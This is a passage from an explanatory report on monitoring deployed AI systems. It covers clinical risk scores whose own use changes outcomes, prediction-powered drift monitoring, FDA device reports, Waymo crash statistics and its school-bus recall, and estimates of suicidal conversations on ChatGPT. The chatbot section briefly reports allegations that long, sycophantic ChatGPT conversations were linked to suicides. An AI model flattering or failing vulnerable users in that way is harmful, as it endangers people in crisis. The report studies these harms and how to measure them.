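A chart that compares outcomes with predictions is still affected by performativity. In the earlier example, follow-up brings readmissions down to 20% among patients with a 40% risk. If their underlying risk rises to 60% and follow-up still halves it, 30% of them are readmitted. That is 50% more than before but still below the predicted 40%, so a CUSUM for excess readmissions stays at or near zero even though the score now understates the underlying risk by 20 percentage points.

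### Updating after an alarm

Like Van Calster and colleagues, Feng and colleagues favour simple updates where data are scarce, as they are in many hospitals. Retraining a model only on recent patients can erase what it learned from earlier ones, while retraining it on every past patient makes it slow to adapt to real change. Guarantees for updating methods are also limited, because a method guaranteed to perform better on average over several years may still perform worse in one year or for one group of patients.

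Those guarantees also assume that the incoming data represent the population the model is meant to describe. If a score is meant to predict risk without follow-up, the data no longer meet that assumption once clinicians start following up the high-risk patients. Updating the model more frequently on these data then repeats the error more often.

Guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) completed in 2024 nevertheless makes planned updates easier. According to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, it lets manufacturers specify changes to a model in advance and make them without a new submission. For a risk score, such a plan would need to state how the update will account for patients whose care the score has already changed. Otherwise a manufacturer could follow an approved plan and still weaken the score's warnings.

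### Estimating what would have happened without treatment

To judge the score itself, a team needs to know the risk for each kind of patient both with and without follow-up. For any one patient, it can observe only one of these. In their readmission study, Feng and colleagues compare ways to estimate the other.

One way to estimate the risk without follow-up is inverse propensity weighting, which gives extra weight to patients who received the less common option. The propensity is a patient's chance of receiving the treatment they received. For example, say 100 similar patients have a predicted risk of 40% without follow-up, and clinicians schedule follow-up for 90 of them. If 4 of the other 10 return to the hospital, each of the 10 counts as 10 patients, and the estimated risk without follow-up is 40 in 100. The estimate is correct here, but it is based on only 10 patients, so its standard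 error is about 15 percentage points, compared with 5 if all 100 had gone without follow-up.

The calculation needs two assumptions when clinicians choose freely. First, every kind of patient must have some chance of each option, a condition called positivity. If clinicians follow up all 100 patients, there are no untreated patients from whom to estimate the untreated risk. Feng and colleagues point out that violations become more likely as the algorithm becomes more accurate, presumably because clinicians then follow it more closely. Second, the records must contain everything that influenced both the clinician's choice and the outcome, a condition called conditional exchangeability, and no test on the data can confirm that they do. If clinicians skipped follow-up for 10 patients because each had a capable relative at home, and nobody recorded that, those 10 are at lower risk than their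 scores suggest.

The study's model gives each patient two predictions, one with a follow-up appointment within five days and one without. The study then describes three options for what a chart should check. The first is the average positive and negative predictive values, which are the shares of "will return" and "won't return" predictions that prove correct. The second is the same values in chosen subgroups. The third is overconfidence, meaning predictions that are further from 50% than the true risk is, by more than a set tolerance.

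| Check | When clinicians choose freely | When a lottery assigns follow-up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Positivity, exchangeability and an initial period to learn how clinicians treat | Known chances of each option | Can miss a failure in one group |
| Predictive values by subgroup | The same, plus a baseline for each group | Known chances, plus a baseline for each group | Depends on choosing the right groups |
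| Overconfidence | Exchangeability only | No further assumption | Harder to interpret, and sensitive to small faults present from the start |

The overconfidence check needs no weights because it compares each outcome with the prediction for the treatment the patient received. If a patient's predicted risk is 40% without a follow-up appointment and 20% with one, and the patient gets the appointment, the check compares the outcome with the 20%. The correct score from the opening example would pass. However, the developer must build a model that predicts both risks. If a score gives only one number, the team has no prediction to compare with the treated patients' outcomes.

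### The readmission simulation

Feng and colleagues tested these options on simulated patients. They trained a model on 5,000 of them, changed the true risks at the 500th monitored patient, and followed each chart for up to 4,000 patients with a 10% limit on false alarms. The twelve scenarios varied which treatment group changed, how large the change was, and whether it affected everyone, a subgroup specified in the monitor, or an unspecified one. They also included an unadjusted chart that ignores performativity.

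That unadjusted chart was the fastest to detect the change when it affected the whole population, but partly because the follow-up had already lowered its readings before anything went wrong. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. Among the charts that adjusted for treatment, the overconfidence check was consistently the most likely to detect the change, and its lead was widest when the change was small or confined to few patients. The study plots the share of runs with an alarm over time and gives no average delays.

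The simulation favoured the overconfidence check. In every scenario, the simulated change moved true risks towards 50% from either side, which made the old predictions too extreme, and this is the fault the check is meant to detect. A change that raised every patient's risk by the same amount might have favoured another chart. The simulation also used only two patient variables and assumed that the team knew almost without error how clinicians chose treatment.

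Randomising follow-up helped only in some cases. For a patient with risks of 40% and 20%, the simulated clinicians scheduled follow-up 77% of the time and the lottery 60%, so the lottery produced less extreme weights. Detection was faster with the lottery when the change affected patients with follow-up, but slower when it affected patients without follow-up, because free choice left more patients in the second group. The overconfidence check worked about equally well with either source of data. Feng and colleagues concluded that running this check on ordinary hospital data was reasonable in their case, though a team might have to recalibrate the model before launch.

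This matters because randomisation can harm patients. In their 2022 proposal, Feng and colleagues described randomly withholding the prediction from some patients' clinicians as the statistically best way to measure a model's performance, but they warned that the ethics need examination. Suppose the hospital in the opening example withholds the score for 50 of the 1,000 high-risk patients, and their clinicians schedule no follow-up. About 10 more patients would return, and the estimate of untreated risk would be accurate only to within 14 percentage points. To be accurate to within 5 points, the hospital would have to withhold the score for about 370 patients, which would lead to about 74 extra readmissions. A hospital with too few appointments for everyone it flags could assign them by lottery without reducing the number of patients treated.

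### A few true labels and many model-made ones

Some outcomes are expensive to establish even when treatment has not changed them. A specialist may have to read a patient's full record to decide whether an AI system summarised it correctly. The specialist's verdict is a true label, but a hospital may be able to afford only a few each week. A second AI model can label thousands of records cheaply, but it makes errors of its own.

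Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. Suppose the second model judges that 12% of 1,500 unchecked summaries are wrong. Specialists check another 100 and find 14 errors, of which the second model caught 9, and it also wrongly rejected one good summary. It therefore counted 10 errors where there were 14, and the team corrects for the difference:

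estimated error rate = 12% + (14% − 10%) = 16%

The correction removes the second model's bias on average, however inaccurate that model is. The combined estimate has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 3.5 for the 100 true labels alone, which makes it about as precise as an estimate from 184 true labels. If the second model's labels had little relation to the truth, they would add noise, so the method uses past data to set their weight.

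The monitor computes a lower bound on the average error since launch and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds the error before launch plus a tolerance. As with an e-process, the team can check at any time, because if the true average error never exceeds that limit, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a level the team chooses.

In the experiments, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. One task was image classification under increasing noise. In another, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200.

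| Task | Average error passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of label | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Answering questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

Model-made labels shortened the delay by about a fifth on the images and an eighth on the questions. The delay depended heavily on the quality of the labelling model. With GPT-4.1, the alarm on the question task came at about step 450, while with the weakest labelling model and a fixed weight it came at step 528, almost no sooner than with true labels alone. A monitor with no true labels raised no alarm on the images during the experiment. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in these tests, so a hospital that wanted 5% would wait longer.

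They describe the false-alarm guarantee as free of assumptions. It holds for any labelling model, but it assumes that the cases given true labels at each step are a random sample from the same population as the unlabelled ones. A hospital that checks only the records that drew complaints would violate this assumption. Averaging the error rate since launch also hides late failures. If a system's error rate is 10% for three years and then rises to 30%, the average takes another year to reach 15%.

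The method also does not address performativity. Its true labels record what happened after treatment, so for the 1,000 high-risk patients they would show a readmission rate of 20%. More of these labels would make that estimate more precise, but they would not show what the rate would have been without treatment.

A small label budget delays detection even before evidence starts to accumulate. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026), a single-author preprint, considers a team that labels one case in 100. If the system fails just after a label, the team learns nothing about the failure for the next 99 cases. Cao proves that, under strict false-alarm control, no rule that schedules labels from past labels alone can avoid a worst-case wait about that long. A team can shorten the wait by monitoring the inputs and labelling many more cases when they shift,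 provided that the harmful change also alters the inputs.

Harmless shifts also trigger labelling under this approach. In one of Cao's tests, a model that predicted incomes from Californian data was applied in two other places with comparable shifts in inputs. Its error fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. After harmless shifts, the rule triggered requests for almost every label, which is more than a hospital with two specialists to read records could supply.

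### Five years of a veterans' health score

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) gives its primary care patients a Care Assessment Needs score, based on their predicted risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) retrospectively audited the performance of scores from 2016 to 2020, using 27.8 million yearly records and no live alarms. The VA began using the version they studied in January 2019. They counted patients as high-risk if their score was in the top tenth, a threshold that several VA programmes use.

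| Scores from December | Mean predicted risk | Patients with the outcome | High-risk patients with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 18.2% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% |

The last column shows the positive predictive value, calculated from the study's classification rates. It fell by 4 percentage points over the whole period, which Kolla and colleagues translate into about 18,000 additional false positives. They link the decline chiefly to the COVID-19 pandemic. But most of it came between the scores of December 2018 and December 2019, and the outcome window for the December 2019 scores closed in March 2020, when the pandemic had barely begun to affect American hospitals. Neither of the study's separate periods, 2016–2018 and 2019–2020, covers the change between those two sets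 of scores.

The score also ranked patients about as well in 2020 as in 2016. In both years, the top tenth contained about 48% of the patients who later died or entered hospital. Because the VA always flags a tenth of its patients, fewer bad outcomes overall meant fewer among those flagged. The fall in the outcome rate from 3.8% to 3.0% accounts for nearly all of the lost predictive value. Kolla and colleagues identified 19 inputs whose distributions had shifted, including telehealth use and hospital admissions, but retraining the model without the suspect inputs did not reduce the drift.

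By the reasoning in the mortgage section, this looks like a change in level that calls for a lower intercept. For the VA, that correction would lower every patient's log-odds by about 0.2. *Validation is not enough*, a longitudinal study of deployed clinical AI, found that calibration often fails early and recommends rolling checks of intercept and slope.

Whether that correction would repair the score depends on why outcomes fell. The December 2019 scores were the first in this record to follow the new version's release. The correction would be right if the VA admitted fewer patients for reasons unrelated to the score, but if the score prompted care that kept veterans out of hospital, it would begin the cycle described at the start of this section. The audit cannot separate these explanations because the VA scored its whole primary-care population, leaving no comparable group without scores.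 With over five million patients, a control chart would have detected the drop almost at once, but it could not have shown why outcomes fell.

Records of what clinicians did with the score would help. *Validation is not enough* found that degradation was more consistently associated with signals from clinical workflow than with changes in the patient population. Fosset and colleagues add that a model can stay accurate but lose its benefit if clinicians stop acting on its alerts. They therefore separate monitoring the model from monitoring patients' health, and would use a formal trial when a hospital needs to know whether the AI system caused a change.

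### What adverse-event reports reveal and miss

The FDA collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports on 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, an average of just over one per device in up to 14 years.

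The reports do reveal some concrete failures. A system that identifies microbes from laboratory cultures accounts for 319 of them, mostly misidentifications, and a blood-glucose monitor with a phone app accounts for 275, mostly wrong readings. Together they account for 63% of the reports. The paper's text attributes over 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but its table attributes 82% to the four largest product categories. Babic and colleagues caution against concluding that these products are worse than others. Nobody knows how often people used each device, and a diligent manufacturer may report more, so both exposure and the reporting rate are missing from the incident equation.

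Many reports also lack details an investigator would need. None of the 943 gives the location of the event. The date is missing from 32%, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation is missing from 30%, compared with 13%. Only two reports are classed as deaths. Both concern users of the glucose monitor, and neither attributes the death to the device.

The forms are better suited to reporting broken equipment than statistical error. A model that has become less accurate for one group of patients has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts reports under an international scheme with 27 top-level categories of device problem, and only one of them covers software, including AI.

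Even a perfect reporting form would miss most errors in a risk score. If the score gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk of readmission and is right, 100 of them still return to hospital. If their true risk has risen to 15%, 150 return, and no one can tell which 50 are the extra ones. Each readmission looks like ordinary bad luck to the clinician who would have to report it, so the error can be seen only by counting readmissions across all 1,000 patients.

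Feng and colleagues proposed that hospital monitoring units share such counts with a national system modelled on the one the FDA uses for drugs. They also proposed that an independent body do the monitoring, because a vendor has an interest in good results. Shared counts would supply the missing exposure data, but they would still need to include the treatment each patient received, or a national database would repeat the hospital's mistake on a larger scale.

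## Robotaxis and the estimation of rare deaths

Driverless taxis have the exposure data that reports on medical devices lack. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, publishes how many miles its cars drive with no human driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires it to report even minor crashes. But deaths are too rare to estimate their rate precisely. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, and at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. A fleet could drive tens of millions of miles without a death and still be more dangerous than the average human driver.

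### The rule of three

Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is then e^(−λ*n*). The upper 95% limit is the rate at which a clean record of that length would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Under this rule, known as the rule of three, the limit after 100 million miles without a death is 3 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the 2022 human rate of 1.34. A fleet needs about 224 million miles without a death to bring the limit down to the human rate. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and got 275 million miles because they used a lower human rate, 1.09.

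A fleet whose true death rate is half the human rate would probably fail this test, because it can expect 1.5 deaths in 224 million miles and has only a 22% chance of none. A test that allows for some deaths needs about 1.6 billion miles to have about an 80% chance of showing that such a fleet beats the 2022 human rate. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Waymo reports 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At the pace of those six months, it would reach 1.6 billion in early 2033.

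### Updating after a death

An overseer who cannot wait that long can keep a running estimate. The method starts from a prior, which is the overseer's belief before seeing the data, written as an imaginary driving record. The real record is then added to it:

estimated rate = (prior deaths + observed deaths) / (prior miles + observed miles)

Statisticians call this a gamma-Poisson update. A gamma distribution describes the uncertainty about the rate, and a Poisson distribution describes how likely each number of deaths is at a given rate. With these two distributions, Bayes' rule reduces to the addition above.

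With a prior of one death in 100 million miles, the estimate after 200 million real miles without a death is one per 300 million. One death in those miles would double the estimate to two per 300 million. The upper 95% limit would rise less, from 1 to about 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles.

The doubling depends on the prior's weight. The three priors below all average one death per 100 million miles.

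| Prior record | Estimate after 200 million miles with no death | Estimate with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 deaths in 10 million miles | 1 per 2,100 million | 1 per 191 million |
| 1 death in 100 million miles | 1 per 300 million | 1 per 150 million |
| 10 deaths in 1,000 million miles | 1 per 120 million | 1 per 109 million |

With the lightest prior, 200 million miles without a death produce an estimate far lower than that distance can justify, and one death then multiplies it by eleven. With the heaviest prior, one death raises the estimate by only a tenth. The overseer should choose the prior's weight before any death occurs, when nobody has a reason to adjust it.

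Simulation can inform the prior. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results support a prior below the human rate, but reconstructions of human crashes cannot reveal mistakes that only the software would make.

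### Waymo's record by severity

Waymo's cars have already driven enough miles to be compared with human drivers on harms more common than death. The table covers Waymo's driverless miles to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its confidence intervals as charts, so those in the table are recalculated from its rates and mileage, with the human benchmark treated as exact.

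| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo's earlier edition, at about 170 million miles, reported a 92% reduction, which also works out to about three crashes. One more crash in the latest data would have made the latest reduction 93%.

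Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers collide, both vehicles' miles are in the denominator. Counting vehicles raises the 2022 national human rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares 1.67 news-reported incidents per million miles in California with a human rate of about 2.1 crashes per million miles. That human rate counts crashes rather than vehicles, and the incident count is incomplete because news reports miss some incidents.

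Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Several choices in the method favour the company. The method raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo's collaboration, used a stricter benchmark of recent car models. It still found 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

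The count of serious crashes may be too low because Waymo requests the police report only if its first filing rated the worst injury as serious or fatal, and then counts the crash only if the police agree. If Waymo first reported an injury as moderate and the police recorded it as serious, the crash is left out, although the same crash between human drivers would count. Including three such crashes would double Waymo's rate, but it would still be about 90% below the rate for human drivers.

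These results don't establish the death rate. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, so any fatal crashes are among the three serious ones. If none of the three was fatal, the upper limit is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If all three were, the estimate is 1.1 and the upper limit is 2.9. The national rate for human drivers, 1.34, lies between those upper limits, but the comparison is rough because the national rate counts people killed rather than fatal crashes and includes freeways.

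### Whether minor crashes predict deaths

Safety engineers often rank harms by severity, from scrapes to deaths, and use the frequent minor ones as leading indicators of the rare severe ones. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) shifted its website's focus to the most severe outcomes, but it still includes minor collisions in its downloadable data. Minor collisions can be used to predict deaths only if the ratio between the two is stable.

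Waymo's figures show that the human ratio of injury crashes to serious crashes does not apply to its vehicles. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every crash with a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo would have had about ten serious crashes for its 183 or so injury crashes. It recorded three, and the chance of three or fewer would be under 1% if the human ratio applied.

A different mix of crashes probably explains much of the gap. Rear-end crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but 17% of the benchmark's. Intersection crashes, which tend to be more violent, make up 8% of Waymo's and 39% of the benchmark's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) extends the comparison of crash types to every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA. This comparison doesn't need mileage data, but without them it cannot show whether any type of crash has become less frequent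 per mile.

Impact speed is a better guide to the risk of deaths than the number of crashes. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 such bumps, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, and 20 hard crashes, each with a one-in-200 chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.101, and the hard crashes account for 99% of it. Halving the total number of crashes by eliminating bumps would reduce expected deaths by only about 0.5%.

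Speed also matters among crashes on the same rung of the ladder. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run into the road near her school. She had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and estimated from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The crash counts as one minor injury on the ladder, but the speeds show how close it came to something worse.

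A risk model of this kind would give an overseer an expected number of deaths long before the actual count is informative. But there have not yet been enough deaths involving driverless cars to check such a model.

### Charts of distance between events

When events are rare, a chart of monthly counts is mostly zeros. An overseer can instead plot the miles driven between consecutive events. Each event adds a point as soon as it happens, and growth in the fleet does not distort the chart.

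If deaths occur at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance that the gap between one death and the next is shorter than *x* miles is 1 − e^(−λ*x*). For a fleet that averages one death per 100 million miles, a gap under 1 million miles has about a 1% chance, so a second death that soon after the first would call for an investigation. A gap of more than 300 million miles has about a 5% chance, by the same calculation as the rule of three, and would be a sign of improvement.

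A rule that tests each gap between crashes separately is slow to detect moderate changes, as a Shewhart chart is. For a fleet with one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, close to Waymo's rate, only 1% of gaps would be shorter than about 15,000 miles. If the rule uses that distance as its limit and the crash rate doubles, each gap still has only a 2% chance of falling below the limit. Charting the distance the fleet drives over ten crashes works better.

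| Alarm when | Average distance to a false alarm | Average distance to an alarm if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| One gap is under 15,000 miles | 150 million miles | 38 million miles |
| Ten crashes occur within 6.2 million miles, in separate groups of ten | 1,500 million miles | 24 million miles |

Grouping does not help with deaths. At one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive a billion miles to record ten, and its software would have changed many times by then.

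### Old miles and new software

Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions, and points out that recent miles dominate the total. More than a third of its miles to June 2026 came from the preceding six months. Researchers studying other safety technologies, such as automatic braking, pool data in the same way, even across manufacturers. Pooling makes the estimates more precise, but it assumes that a new version is about as safe as the old ones.

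A single software version rarely drives far enough for its death rate to be estimated separately. Waymo widely deployed one release in mid-September 2025 and began replacing it on 5 November. The fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, so this release covered roughly 16 million miles. If there were no deaths in that distance, the upper limit on the release's death rate would be about 19 per 100 million miles, or 14 times the human rate.

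One compromise is to give miles from earlier releases less weight. An overseer who gives 200 million earlier miles half weight adds 100 million miles to the denominator of the gamma-Poisson estimate and counts each death in those miles as half a death. But reducing the weight with every release limits how much evidence can accumulate. If the fleet drives 16 million miles on each release, and every new release cuts the weight of all earlier miles by 10%, the total can never exceed the equivalent of 160 million full-weight miles, so the fleet would never reach the 224 million that the rule of three requires. Doubling the distance driven between releases would double this limit.

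The size of the discount should depend on what changed. A new map of one city gives little reason to doubt the record elsewhere, but a new method of predicting what other drivers will do could affect every mile. Waymo tests each release against safety criteria before deploying it, and most of the evidence about a new version's risk of killing someone has to come from those tests.

### Corrective action and reliability growth

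Failures that are more common than deaths can show whether successive versions are improving. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt a routine used in other branches of engineering, the failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. Staff record each failure with its severity, the software version and the exposure. They look for the cause, change the system, and compare the failure rate before and after the change. Pan and colleagues treat retraining a model or tightening its permissions as a repair, like replacing a part in a machine.

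A reliability-growth model estimates whether the failure rate falls as repairs accumulate. In their example, the expected number of failures in month *t* is

miles driven × exp(α + β*t*)

A negative β means that failures per mile fall each month. They fitted this model to 479 disengagements (cases where a test car left autonomous mode) on California roads from December 2017 to November 2019. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

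| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

Cruise and Pony AI improved. Waymo had the lowest rate, but its decline could be chance. Its monthly counts varied about twice as much as a Poisson distribution predicts, and when Pan and colleagues widened the standard error to account for this, the decline was no longer even weakly significant. An overseer who ignored the extra variation might have concluded, without good evidence, that Waymo's updates had lowered its rate.

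A disengagement rate can also fall because the cars are driving easier routes, and disengagements miss any hazard that nobody noticed. If a car drove past a stopped school bus without disengaging, the error would not appear in the disengagement record, and it would appear in the crash statistics only if the car hit someone.

### The school-bus violations

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed its 20 August software release, which changed how its cars predict the behaviour of other road users. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars then stopped or slowed for a school bus but drove on while children could still be crossing, because the software misclassified the cars as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The error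 came from the interaction between the new predictions and an older feature for keeping out of the way of buses.

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of one of its vehicles passing a stopped school bus. NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about a violation in Atlanta on the same date, and opened an investigation on 17 October with only that incident on file. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA investigators correctly inferred that other such incidents were likely because Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, had documented 19 by 24 November. That day, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had fixed the software.

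Waymo had already investigated a rise in the rate of these events during October and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to update the software before the next scheduled release, and the company updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board decided on a formal recall on 2 December. In its 10 December report on the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions. Every car already had the new software, so the recall did not change how the cars drove, but it gave NHTSA a dated claim to test.

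The violations continued, and by 5 December the Austin district had counted 20. A district spokesperson told CBS News that the twentieth citation came after the announced fix (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*). Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the count had reached 23 by late January. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of those occurred before the August release, the fault Waymo described cannot explain them.

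At least one later violation happened differently. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an empty Waymo car in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped correctly and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This could have happened even if the November update worked perfectly. An overseer who records only "passed a school bus" would count software failures and remote-assistance failures together, although they need different repairs.

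Five human drivers passed the same bus. School Bus Fleet cites reports of thousands of such violations in Austin that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. These figures can't show whether robotaxis or human drivers were more likely to pass a stopped bus, because they don't include how many stopped buses each group encountered.

Waymo could also have restricted where or when its cars drove, as it did in two other 2026 recalls while it worked on a remedy. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened weather limits in one recall after cars drove into floodwater, and limited freeway driving in the other because cars could enter closed construction zones. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school, and was still asking in late January.

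On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report, says most of the incidents came after Waymo finished the update. The update therefore did not end the violations, but it may still have made them less frequent. Waymo's vehicles drove about 16 million miles on the faulty release, while the fleet drove about 100 million in the first half of 2026 alone. If there had been 10 violations in the first period and 15 in the second, most would have followed the update even though the rate per mile fell by 76%.

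Miles are a poor measure of exposure here because a car can break this law only when it meets a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had met one, and which software version was running in each incident. Those answers would allow a proper comparison before and after the fix. Outsiders cannot make that comparison because even the total number of incidents is confidential in NHTSA's filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

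Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. The rule of three can turn that absence of citations into an upper limit on the rate of violations. In January the company said its cars met thousands of school buses a week. Suppose they met 2,000 a week over about 20 school weeks between March and November, or 40,000 in all. The upper limit would be about one violation in 13,000 encounters if every violation led to a citation, and about one in 3,300 if only a quarter did.

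## Chatbots and conversations about suicide

Nobody records most of what happens after a person who is thinking about suicide closes a chatbot, whereas a school bus camera records a robotaxi that drives past. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her parents, therapist or best friend.

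Few deaths linked to chatbot conversations reach the public record. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, mentions at least seven suicides linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 and at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It cautions that these links do not establish what caused each case. An overseer cannot calculate a harm rate from so few cases of uncertain cause, but can instead estimate how many people talk to chatbots about suicide and how often the chatbot responds badly.

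### OpenAI's estimate

The most widely used figure is OpenAI's estimate, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this share was about 1.2 million people, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show 'suicidal intent' on ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This second estimate is a share of messages rather than people and uses a broader definition, so neither share can be derived from the other.

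To produce these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the warning signs, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used an automated system to flag real conversations that matched. It gave no sample size, error rates or margin of error. It called the figures an initial analysis and warned that they could shift significantly as its methods and users changed.

The weekly share also does not determine how many users are affected over a year. That figure could range from 0.15% of users, if the same people showed these signs every week, to almost 8%, if different people did each week.

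OpenAI has published newer user counts but apparently no newer share. It reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) and more than one billion in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026). If the share is still 0.15%, a billion users would mean 1.5 million people a week, but nobody outside the company can check whether it has changed. NPR (2026) was still using the 2025 figure in September.

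Other companies have published less. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with helplines, but does not give the share of users flagged. Mengesha and colleagues found that Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026.

### Counting rare cases with an imperfect classifier

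When few users are at risk, even an accurate classifier flags mostly people who are not at risk. Its sensitivity is the share of at-risk users it flags, and its specificity is the share of other users it does not flag. Suppose 0.15% of a million users are at risk and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90%. The table shows the result for two values of specificity. The sensitivity and specificity values are invented because OpenAI has not published its own.

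| Per million users | Specificity 99.5% | Specificity 99.6% |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk users flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Other users flagged | 4,993 | 3,994 |
| All users flagged | 6,343 | 5,344 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 21% | 25% |

The less specific classifier flags 0.63% of users, over four times the share who are truly at risk. If engineers raise its specificity by a tenth of a percentage point, the number of flags falls by 16%, although the users have not changed. A monitoring team that plotted flags over time could mistake this drop for an improvement in users' mental health. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect its numbers, and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones.

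If a team knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

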